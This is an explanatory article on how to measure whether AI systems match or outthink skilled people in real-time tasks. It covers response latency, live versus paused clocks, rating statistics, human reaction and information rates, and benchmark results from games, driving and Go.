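# Matching or outthinking a talented human in real time: how to test an AI for it, and what a gradual path there would look like

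## What counts as matching or outthinking a person in real time

In artificial intelligence (AI), real-time performance is the ability to perceive, decide and act well while the surroundings keep changing. Driving, arguing, playing football and minding a toddler all require it. Most tests of AI have not required it, because the examiner sets a problem and waits for an answer. Aggarwal and Welleck point out in *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) that much recent progress, for instance in mathematics and software engineering, came on problems that give the system time to deliberate between actions. Whether an AI can match or outthink a talented person in real time is a separate question, because a good answer can arrive too late to be useful.

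*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model playing Snake, a computer game in which the player steers a snake around a grid, one square at a time, towards food and away from obstacles. The model read a description of the board and picked a direction, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds whether or not anyone steered it. At step 201 the model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it had read. The reply took 824 milliseconds, and by then the snake had moved one square further down. When the turn took effect at step 203, the snake ran into a fatal decoy.

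Two delays matter here. Response latency is the time from the moment an AI observes a situation to the moment its answer is ready, 824 milliseconds in this case. Action age runs from the same observation to the moment the action takes effect, so it also includes any wait for the game's next step. If the observation happens at time $t^o$, the response at $t^r$ and the action at $t^a$, then

$$L = t^r - t^o, \qquad A = t^a - t^o.$$

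If the model read the board just as step 201 began, its turn command was two full steps old, or about 1.3 seconds, when the snake turned. The outcome depends on the board at $t^a$, so whether the move still makes sense depends on action age. A faster reply would have helped only if it had arrived in time for the earlier step.

### Untimed, timed and live tasks

Tasks differ in what happens while the player thinks. In an untimed task, such as a take-home exam, the problem stays the same and a student can spend an hour or a week on one question. In a timed task, such as chess with a clock, the problem also stays the same while the player thinks, but thinking uses up limited time. In a live task, which researchers usually call a real-time task, the problem changes while the player thinks. A driver who pauses to consider a junction is still rolling towards it, and in a conversation the other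 person carries on talking, changes the subject or takes offence at the silence.

AI courses teach the same division under other names. The table in National University of Singapore's *Environment types* lists chess without a clock as static, chess with a clock as "semi" and taxi driving as not static. Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, adds that in a live environment, an agent that is still deliberating has in effect decided to do nothing. Deliberating can be worse than doing nothing. In the games that Pan and colleagues ran, the last command stays in force until a new one arrives, so a character who was running towards an enemy keeps running. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that hazards emerge, opportunities appear and other players move while an agent is still thinking.

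A countdown in the corner of the screen does not make a task live. Aggarwal and Welleck needed a strict rule on this, because they had AI programs build a hundred small video games and wanted each one to depend on acting in time. Under their rule, a player who follows a schedule without looking at the screen must not be able to play the game well. Watching the last few moments must be enough to choose a good action, which keeps out games of pure luck and games that turn on remembering something long gone. And some useful action must lose value while the player hesitates, because the scene has changed. They state this last condition exactly. Write $Q(H,a)$ for the result that a player can expect after taking action $a$ next, given everything seen so far ($H$), and playing as well as possible from then on. Let $H'$ be the history a moment later, if the player has done nothing in the meantime.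 Then for some action and some moment

$$Q(H',a) < Q(H,a)$$

$$Q(H',a) - Q(H',\text{nothing}) < Q(H,a) - Q(H,\text{nothing}).$$

The second inequality excludes games in which delay makes everything worse by the same amount. It requires the action to lose value relative to doing nothing. One of their games passes easily. The player must type a code by clicking keys that drift and rotate across the screen, and a click aimed at where a key was a second ago misses it. Chess played with a clock fails because a knight that can take the queen can still take it until the player's time runs out, and the rule expressly ignores losses that come only from a shrinking deadline.

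How live a task is also depends on how fast the player is. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) models a live world as one that updates at a fixed interval. If the player's answer is ready when the interval ends, the world applies it; if not, the world moves on without it. When the interval is long enough for every answer to be ready in time, a live world is no different from one that waits for the player. A garden changes while its owner thinks about it, but too slowly to matter. A game of Snake at one and a half moves a second is comfortable for most people but far too fast for a program that needs twenty seconds to reply.

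Testers can run the same game twice, once on a live clock, where the world keeps moving while the AI computes, and once on a paused clock, where the world stops until the AI answers. Comparing the results shows whether an AI that fails on the live clock doesn't know what to do or works it out too late.

### What a win can rest on

An AI matches a person at a real-time task when it does about as well as that person under time pressure. It outthinks the person when both have equal time, attempts and information, and it wins through better judgement. Saying that an AI outthought someone is a much stronger claim than saying that it won, because it can also win for reasons other than judgement.

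One person can outdo another through better judgement, faster thought, more labour, or quicker senses and reflexes. If two people read the same tenancy agreement for ten minutes and only one sees that the clause about leaving early is worthless, that person has shown better judgement. If two shoppers both add up a basket of groceries correctly but one has the total before reaching the till, the difference is speed of thought. Twenty people combing a field for a lost ring will usually find it before one person who is better at searching, because they can put in more labour. Someone who catches a glass as it slides off the table has quicker eyes and hands than the others in the room, but not a better idea. Senses and reflexes belong together here because both concern getting information into the mind and actions out of it, rather than the thinking in between.

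Wins by machines tend to mix judgement and reflex. Aggarwal and Welleck allowed GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write and run code during their games. Instead of learning to click the drifting keys itself, it wrote a short program that found each key by matching its image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Deciding to write the program took judgement, while the clicking was a reflex that a person with a mouse could not copy. The final score alone does not show how much each contributed.

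Speed and judgement are harder to separate in a machine than in the grocery shop example. A program that thinks ten times as fast as its opponent can answer in a tenth of the time, or it can take the same time, think ten times as much and answer better. Some would credit the better answer to thought and others to labour, particularly if the program spent the time going through options that no person could have listed. Winning by searching more options, making more attempts, running more copies or working longer hours is out-working, but people can disagree about where out-working ends and out-thinking begins. Concern about fair terms predates today's language models. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) is entirely about fairness in contests between AI and human game players.

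### How a language model thinks, and why it takes time

Most of the systems now being tested are language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A language model reads and writes in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. It writes them one at a time, and before each new token it takes into account all the text so far, including what it has just written.

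A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it does little calculation for an answer it gives immediately. A model asked for 17 × 24 with no working has to produce 408 almost at once. If it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can use those results and only has an easy addition left to do. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out a long train of thought like this, sometimes thousands of tokens, before it answers.

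Developers usually train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. When the reward depends on the final answer, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as splitting up a problem, checking a step or abandoning an approach that has failed. These habits all use tokens, which is why a reasoning model's answers tend to improve when it has more time to compute.

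*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reasoning effort on fifty games and web tasks. With the clock paused, switching from low to high effort raised the success rate of all six models compared. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 42% to 58% and Claude Opus 5 from 62% to 70%. An eight-point gain is only four tasks out of fifty, which could be luck for a single model, but luck is a less likely explanation for gains in all six. With the clock running, higher effort helped less consistently and lowered the success rate of some models.

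Tokens take time to write. Tang and colleagues describe a game of gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, with ten seconds for each move. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that it had ten seconds, then went over the coordinates repeatedly. It gave its first move after 1,501 tokens and 12.52 seconds, so it forfeited the turn. The model failed to fit its thinking to the time available. Gomoku with a time limit on each move is close to a timed task, and the model didn't need faster reflexes.

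People learn early to ration their thinking this way. Schneider and colleagues give the examples of running for a bus, planning an important decision with care and using every remaining minute on the hardest exam question. They blame language models' weakness at this on training with code, mathematics and computer use, where the task doesn't change while the model thinks, so nothing in the reward teaches it that the delay can outweigh the benefit of more thought. Designers can instead cap how long a model thinks. Wen and colleagues compare "reactive" agents, which reason within a tight limit to answer quickly, with "planning" agents, which reason at length and accept the delay. A fixed choice between the two suits only some moments of a game.

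On its own, a language model only reads and writes tokens. To play Snake, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model observations and carries out its chosen actions. In this literature, an agent is usually a model together with its harness. The harness that Pan and colleagues built turns the current state of the game into text, lists the legal moves, sends both to the model and applies the reply. It is allowed to calculate distances and timings from the current board, but not to look ahead. Because the model receives the game as text, it doesn't have to interpret the screen as a human player does. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore leave out the errors and delays of vision.

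### Ahead in one live task, far behind in another

AI will probably overtake people in real time at different times for different tasks. In the live trials of Tang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% of web tasks against 7.3% for people, while in games people reached 72.0% and the best agent 31.7%. The web tasks, such as winning an online auction under a price limit, came with detailed and unfamiliar rules, which a language model takes in quickly. Frequent correction helped in the games, where people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

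The human participants were 27 volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and they were not chosen for talent. Someone who buys concert tickets for a living might do far better than 7.3%. The agents also got a list with each screenshot of the things on the screen that they could click or type into, and the time they took to move the mouse did not count against them. But they saw only one frame per second. So neither result measures judgement alone. The web result also depends on knowledge and some help with perceiving the screen, while slow thinking and poor sight affect the games result.

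The phrase "human-level" hides all this. The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* recommends dropping it because people differ widely and ability has many dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better than any human at one thing and useless at everything else. The post adds that if the phrase means being the best at everything, then no human has human-level intelligence. Readers who replied disagreed about what it means. One took it to mean the average person, and another took it to mean anyone above the bottom tenth at the task. The bar for a talented human, meaning a person near the top of those who practise a skill, is higher than both, but how near the top still has to be settled for each comparison.

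Keeping pace is also a matter of degree. Aggarwal and Welleck ran the same games at normal speed, slowed down and paused, and their strongest model solved more of them at each slower setting. This suggests measuring the gap between an AI and a given person by how much the world must slow down before the AI does as well. An AI that matches the person at half speed is much closer than one that does so only when the world is paused.

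To make a test fair, its designers should first choose the person the AI will face and how many trials the two will play. Next, they should set the clock and decide whether it runs while the AI computes. It makes sense to set how many attempts, copies and hours each side may use only after those decisions. The designers should then set what each side may see and how quickly it may move. They should choose the tasks last and include some that neither side has met before.

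## Choosing the person to compare with, and how many trials are enough

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, won all five games of a series against Fan Hui, the European champion. Fortune (2016) called it the first time a computer had beaten a human professional without a handicap. The result showed that a machine could beat a professional, but not whether it could beat the best. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that Fan held the professional rank of 2 dan, while AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol, held 9 dan, and that some commentators stressed the gap between the two players. Lee lost 4–1 in March 2016 (Brueck, 2016, *Google AI Wins Final Go Match*).

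Chess ratings show how wide such gulfs can be. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives every player a number based on past results and predicts scores from the difference between two players' numbers. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A can expect to score, per game,

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

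The Elo formula gives a player an expected score of 0.5 per game against an equally rated opponent and about 0.91 against one rated 400 points lower. The International Chess Federation's list starts at 1,400, its grandmaster title requires 2,500, and Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2,882 in 2014. The formula predicts that a player at the bottom of the list would score about one point against Carlsen in 5,000 games. Nobody has tested this with actual games, and the formula is less reliable across such large rating gaps. Most people who know the rules of chess would do worse than that player.

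An AI can spend years inside this range, beating most players and losing to the best. For an AI with a rating of 2,500, the formula gives these results (the second and third ratings are only typical values):

| Opponent | Rating | AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Novice at the bottom of the federation's list | 1,400 | 99.8% |
| Ordinary club player | 1,700 | 99% |
| Regional champion | 2,300 | 76% |
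| Carlsen at his peak | 2,882 | 10% |

Even "talented human" is too broad a term to settle the result. A grandmaster and a world champion are both near the top of those who play, but the AI would match the grandmaster and lose heavily to the world champion.

In other fields it is hard to find anyone who is reliably good. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites a 1992 survey of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters perform well, but clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and people who select job applicants do not. Sotala attributes the difference to feedback. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whereas someone who rejects an applicant seldom learns how that person would have done. Where feedback is poor, experienced practitioners may be little better than novices,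 so matching a recruiter with twenty years' experience may not show that an AI is good at recruiting.

Where expertise is real, experts usually recognise a situation and know at once what to do, while novices have to reason through the options. Sotala retells the case of a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and unaffected by water. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known was there. He could not explain his decision at the time. A live test against people like him compares the AI with their years of experience as well as their reasoning on the spot.

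### How quickly people react, talk and read

The simplest human response is to press a button when a signal appears. *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that this took a large sample of adults 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after subtracting the computer's delays. Responding takes longer when people have to choose between options. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps had lit up, and found that reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Later experiments put the rate at about 5 bits a second, so each doubling of the options adds roughly 200 milliseconds.

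People seem to break these limits in conversation. Stivers and colleagues, in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), timed the gap between yes-or-no questions and their answers in ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives their average as 208 milliseconds, with a range from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 59 milliseconds between turns. Yet *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) notes that people in laboratories need 600 to 800 milliseconds to name a drawing of a common object, and often more than a second to prepare a simple sentence.

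They manage it by starting early. A customer who hears a barista begin "What can" already knows what to prepare. Meyer describes an experiment in which people answered quiz questions about a film character "also called 007". They answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when that clue came early in the question than when it came at the end. Even so, they took 650 milliseconds on average, more than twice the usual gap in conversation. According to *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences*, many quick turns in ordinary talk are only an "mm-hm" or open with a filler word, so the comparison isn't exact. For a fair test, the AI should hear a question as the speaker says it. If it receives the whole question only at the end, it has to start preparing its answer when a person would have largely finished doing so.

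Longer exchanges depend on how fast people speak and read. English speakers giving instruction should aim for about 160 words a minute so that the audience can follow comfortably. People read faster than that. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* and estimated a rate of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction. In a debate on screen, writing faster is therefore an advantage only until the reader can't keep up.

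### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put typing, talking, reading and gaming on a single scale and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits pick out one possibility from about a thousand. If a person might take any of several actions $a_i$ in the next second, with probabilities $p(a_i)$, the uncertainty about what they will do is the entropy

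$$H(A) = -\sum_i p(a_i)\log_2 p(a_i).$$

Some of that uncertainty is noise. To remove it, Zheng and Meister subtract the uncertainty that would remain for an observer who knew the full context $C$, meaning the task and everything the person had done so far:

$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C).$$

When a typist copies a manuscript perfectly, there is nothing to subtract, because anyone with the manuscript knows which key comes next. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word and about one bit a character, that comes to 10 bits a second. A character carries so little information because English is predictable. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random letters. Striking a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't add to the rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) also notes that the rate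 covers only what changes the outcome of the task.

The other activities give figures within about a factor of five. A record-holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfold studied the scrambled cube, whose arrangement holds 65 bits, for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7. The lowest figure is 4.9, for memorising binary digits, and the highest is 30 to 50, for recognising objects in half a second. Zheng and Meister call many of their numbers rough estimates, probably accurate to within a factor of two. Some look rougher than that. For Tetris, they allow 36 placements for each piece and three to four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits a second, but they report about 7.

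They answer several objections. Stories of photographic memory suggest a much higher rate, but people with that gift should win memory contests, and the champions there stay near 10 bits a second. An artist who drew a city from memory after a 45-minute helicopter flight would have needed only about 4 bits a second, even if he had correctly drawn a thousand buildings in a thousand possible styles. The feeling of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail is an illusion, because eyesight is sharp only near the centre of gaze. They also address the suggestion that the brain absorbs far more unconsciously. Kittens raised among vertical stripes had brains that adapted to the narrower range of angles, but learning that range takes about two bits.

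That last reply is the weakest, since it covers only one kind of unconscious learning. The method also requires a task with a definite right answer, so it excludes dancing, as Zheng and Meister say. It doesn't account for the constant small corrections that keep a dancer upright, either. The estimate is more convincing as a limit on deliberate choices than on everything the brain does.

For a contest of thinking, the main drawback is that bits count the alternatives and ignore the quality of the choice. If a chess player has 32 equally likely moves, choosing one conveys five bits whether it wins the game or loses the queen. The figure is more useful for designing controls. People play at full strength while making a handful of meaningful choices a second, so an AI that can make thousands has an advantage even if its judgement is no better.

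### A driver who never looks away

Sometimes the right person to compare with doesn't exist. Crash statistics compare an automated car with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or reading a message. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, wanted a stricter comparison, so it built a software model of a driver called NIEON, short for non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict.

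The difficult part is deciding when such a driver would react. Engström and colleagues at Waymo based the timing on surprise. A driver approaching a side road expects the car waiting there to stay put, so their model measures reaction time from when that car begins to contradict the expectation, rather than from when it first comes into view. The driver reacts later if the car creeps forward than if it darts out, because the evidence builds more slowly. The researchers fitted these delays to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, then added the braking and steering that people typically use to avoid a collision.

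In 2022 Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, put the NIEON model into simulations of real fatal crashes, in place of the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's automated driver avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%. The difference in collisions is one crash in eight, in a small set, and Waymo was testing its own product against its own model. NIEON is also a demanding comparator only in its attention. No person can watch the road perfectly for a whole journey, but the model's reactions and steering are ordinary, and a rally driver might avoid crashes that it can't.

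Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used newer data from real roads, comparing 56.7 million miles driven by driverless Waymo cars with human crash rates in the same areas. The Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. Real driving gives better evidence than a simulation does that the cars are safer than the average driver, but that average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars would do against someone sober and attentive. Serious crashes are also so rare that, even after all those miles, the true reduction could have been anywhere from 39% to 99%.

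### How many trials are enough

Contests between people and machines usually rest on far fewer trials. Sony's table-tennis robot Ace, for example, won three of five matches in one set of trials. If a player's true chance of winning each match is $p$, the chance of exactly $k$ wins in $n$ matches is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Three wins in five are consistent with a true win rate $p$ anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If $p$ were 15%, three or more wins in five would happen about one time in forty. If $p$ were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare. Statisticians conventionally keep every value between two such limits. In Elo terms, the winner could be anywhere from about 300 points weaker than the loser to about 500 points stronger.

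AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui was less conclusive than it looked. Taken alone, that result is consistent with any true win rate above about 48%, and the 4–1 result against Lee is consistent with any rate above about 28%. Winning 60 games out of 100 narrows the range to roughly 50% to 70%. A score of 55% clearly rules out an even match only after nearly 400 games.

These calculations assume that every game is an independent repeat of the last, but people tire, lose heart and learn. A hundred games against one person show only how the AI does against that person, so a claim about grandmasters in general needs games against several of them. An AI with a long unbeaten record may also have a weakness that nobody has yet looked hard enough to find. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* describes how the research group FAR AI ran a program through more than a million games against KataGo, one of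 the strongest Go programs. The program found a plan that a human could learn, and a player named Pelrine used it to beat KataGo.

### Measuring a lead with a handicap

When one side wins every game, the Elo formula puts its lead at infinity, and playing more games on the same terms doesn't help measure it. Giving the weaker side a head start makes the contest close again, and the head start needed for an even score measures the lead. Go players do this by placing stones on the board before the stronger player's first move. The older programs Zen and Crazy Stone could beat 9-dan professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

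In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Lantz's *go lives* describes that handicap as roughly one extra move at the start, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that it gave him an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. Shin still resigned the first game after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points, after using a long, well-known opening sequence to settle a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate it. In the third he avoided fights and won by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

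Shin also had more time, with five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports, had to stop computing while Shin thought. The series therefore measures KataGo's lead under those limits, and with more time, KataGo's lead might have been bigger.

Before the match, some analysts had suggested that a top player might need six stones. Two wins at two stones make that hard to believe, but they don't show that two stones make an even match, since a 2–1 result is consistent with almost any true win rate. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he had never beaten a comparably strong program on those terms in practice. The human standard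 also changes over time. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought even three stones would have been difficult without the ten years professionals have spent training with AI.

Some headlines left out the handicap. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* mentions it only in the article, where Shin also says that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also omits it from the title. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that people had retaken the lead at Go.

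## Keeping the clock running while the AI thinks

A language model's delay has two main parts. The model first reads its input, such as the rules and the current state of a game, and it can process all of that text together. Then it writes its reply one token at a time. If the reply has $N$ tokens, the response latency is roughly

$$L \approx T_{\text{read}} + N \times t_{\text{token}},$$

where $T_{\text{read}}$ is the reading time and $t_{\text{token}}$ is the time it takes to write one token. A reasoning model's train of thought counts towards $N$, even if the harness discards it and keeps only the final move.

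A model that writes 2,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes 20 seconds, plus the time to read its input. If it had to answer in 250 milliseconds, about the time a person takes to press a button after a signal, it could write only 25 tokens at that speed. That is enough to name a move but rarely enough to work one out. To write all 2,000 tokens in that time, it would need a speed of 8,000 tokens a second. These figures leave no time for reading. If reading took 100 of the 250 milliseconds, the model could write only 15 tokens at its original speed.

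Action age also includes the wait until the world accepts a move. In a game that advances in steps of length $\tau$, a model that observes the board at the start of a step has an action age of

$$A = \tau \left\lceil \frac{L}{\tau} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Because of the rounding, a faster reply sometimes gains nothing. In the Snake game from earlier, with its steps of 667 milliseconds, cutting the latency from 824 milliseconds to 700 would have left the action age at two steps, while cutting it to 650 would have halved it.

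### What the two clocks can show

An AI that scores poorly whether or not the clock pauses while it thinks makes bad choices even with unlimited time, and faster hardware won't help it much. If it scores poorly only when the clock keeps running, it can choose well but responds too slowly.

The comparison can mislead. A poor score on the paused clock can also come from a harness that describes the game badly. A model that scores almost nothing on the paused clock can't score much lower on the live one, so a small drop doesn't show that it is quick. In a contest between AIs, the live clock also handicaps the opponents, so a slow model may lose little if they are even slower.

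### RealtimeBench: the better player loses when the game keeps moving

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game, to make this comparison. Besides Snake, the games are Mario (running and jumping past enemies), Tetris (fitting falling pieces together), Temple (dodging obstacles on a run), River (steering and shooting from a plane) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). Each game has ten tasks for the final test, and the rest are for developing and choosing improvements. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake or 260 lines in Tetris.

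The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds to reply on average, and Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, which means it scores a list of possible choices instead of writing an answer in prose. Both received the same descriptions of the game and the same legal moves.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
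|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol was ahead of Jev in five of the six games with the clock paused, but behind in all six with it running. On the live clock, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51, about 3% of its paused average, while Jev averaged 13.51, about 48% of its paused average.

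Snake moves the snake one step every 667 milliseconds, so the snake takes 28 steps during a 19-second reply, and the new command takes effect on the 29th. The 19 seconds is an average over all six games and slightly overstates the delay in Snake, where GPT-6.1-sol's median reply took 14 seconds, or 21 steps. That is still far too slow to steer the snake. On the live clock, the model ate about one piece of food in every ten games, compared with about 36 pieces a game on the paused clock.

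In Tetris, a piece takes about nine seconds to fall the 20 rows of a standard board at the slowest setting. GPT-6.1-sol's median reply took 31 seconds, so the piece had usually landed long before the reply came, and the model cleared no lines. With the clock paused, it cleared about 148 lines a game, so it could play the game when given enough time.

Pan and colleagues also ran the games at 1.5 and 2 times the live speed. Jev's average fell to 10.9 and then 6.6, while GPT-6.1-sol's stayed at about 1.5. This stability doesn't show that GPT-6.1-sol coped well with the faster games. Several much weaker models got exactly the same score as it did in Snake, 0.12, which suggests that a player gets roughly that score without steering usefully.

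Bird is the exception, since Jev did no worse with the clock running. In that game the model picks a schedule of flaps that continues until its next reply. Pan and colleagues suggest that planning ahead protects it from delay, although they didn't test this separately. Jev also played Bird poorly with the clock paused, so its performance had little room to drop.

Speed alone didn't produce good play either. Of the 13 models tested on the live clock, the decision model StartLux 27B had the highest average score, 16.62, and took 0.82 seconds to reply. The fastest model, JevK5 4B, took 0.25 seconds and scored only 7.42. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of adjustable values. Clef 27B took more than twice as long to reply as its smaller relative, Clef-flash 9B, but scored more than twice as high. Once replies arrive in under a second, a model with better judgement can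 score higher even if it takes a few hundred milliseconds longer.

These scores are hard to compare with human play because the models read text instead of a screen and the targets are fixed numbers rather than results from human players. A score of 16.62 could be far below a novice's or close to it. Temple's live clock also runs at only 30% to 70% of the original game's speed. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol only at medium reasoning effort, so the results don't show how it would do if it thought less before each move.

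### Counting time in tokens

Latency in seconds depends on the hardware, the network and how busy the provider's servers are. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* avoids this by counting time in tokens. In its test environment, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the world advances each time the model has had time to write a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000 per step. This relies on the second term of the latency formula, because a model writing at a steady speed takes a predictable time to write a given number of tokens. Other teams can therefore repeat the test under the same time pressure on different hardware.

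The environment has three games. In Freeway the agent crosses a road with traffic in both directions, in Snake apples appear and then vanish, and in Overcooked the agent prepares meals with a scripted partner that doesn't wait for it. If the agent has no move ready, it keeps going in the same direction, or stands idle in Overcooked. The researchers could also make each game harder, for instance by adding obstacles to Snake.

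They compared agents built on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reactive agent used V3, which answers without a long train of thought, and chose a move at every step. The planning agent used the reasoning model R1 and carried out a series of moves after each round of thinking. Each agent played 32 games in each setting, and scores ran from 0 to 1.

With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. In Snake, it went for the nearest apple and trapped itself a few moves later. The planning agent struggled under time pressure instead. On medium games, it scored 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step but 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of Snake, it was still reasoning about the first step's board after the snake had moved on, and it then followed the outdated plan into a wall.

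Cutting the reasoning short made things worse. When the researchers stopped R1 at the token limit, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, because unfinished reasoning usually contains no move. They also tried having R1 write a small program to choose the moves. That helped in Freeway, where a simple procedure works, but not in Snake or Overcooked. They proposed running a planner and a reactor side by side instead.

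These games are slower than they sound. At 100 tokens a second, a step of 4,000 tokens lasts 40 seconds and a step of 32,000 lasts more than five minutes, so the planning agent's performance collapsed at a pace that most people would find tediously slow. By comparison, a model would have to write 6,000 tokens a second to have 4,000 for each step of the Snake game in RealtimeBench. The results describe the trade-off between speed and thought well, but they don't show how either agent would perform at human speed.

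### When the opponents keep moving

Unlike a falling Tetris piece, an opponent can exploit a delay. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models command identical armies against each other on a map of hexagons, only part of which was visible to each side. The models played one version with turns and unlimited time, and another in which the battle continued while they thought.

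Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, won all its turn-based games and came first of 14 models. In the live version it won 21% of its games and came 17th of 18. The two rankings include partly different models, so the fall in rank is only a rough measure. Two pairs of closely related models make a better comparison. In each pair, one version reasons at length and the other, labelled "Instruct", answers directly.

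| Model | Turn-based wins | Live wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |

The ranking within each pair reversed when the clock kept running. The direct version of Qwen made more errors when issuing commands than the reasoning version, but it took 492 actions a game compared with 95. Part of its advantage in live play came from taking more actions, and the win rate can't separate that from the value of acting on fresh information.

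A model's place in the live ranking also depends on who runs it and on what hardware. GLM-4.6 ranked fourth in the turn-based version but first in the live one, and Li and colleagues credit this partly to its fast servers. The same model might have ranked much lower on slower servers.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, tested models in a shooting game with four kinds of match: four agents collecting coins together while gun turrets fire at them, one agent doing the coin task alone, four agents fighting until one is left, and two teams of two playing against each other. The models saw the screen and a text description, with their long reasoning switched off. The game either waited for every agent or moved on every 250 or 40 milliseconds.

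The performance of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which typically took 3.2 seconds to reply, declined most. Its score on the team coin task, out of 1, was 0.78 when the game waited for its replies, 0.13 at 250 milliseconds and 0.04 at 40. Its shots hit 82% of the time when the game waited and 23% at the fastest setting, because the target had usually moved. It was also too slow to dodge when a turret locked on to it, and the share of those attacks that hit it rose from 31% to 89%.

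Outdated decisions explain only part of this fall. In this game a command lasts for one step, and the character then stands still until the next command arrives. At 3.2 seconds a reply, a Gemini character acts in about one step in 13 at the slower live setting and about one in 81 at the faster, and stands still the rest of the time. In RealtimeBench a slow model's character would keep moving, possibly in the wrong direction. How a test handles the time between replies can change a live score a great deal, so any report of a live score should state it.

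The fighting matches produced a misleading improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored 0.18 in the four-way fight with turns and 0.21 with the clock running. Wang and colleagues explain that the stronger models played worse with the clock running, which slightly raised the weaker models' scores even though they played no better.

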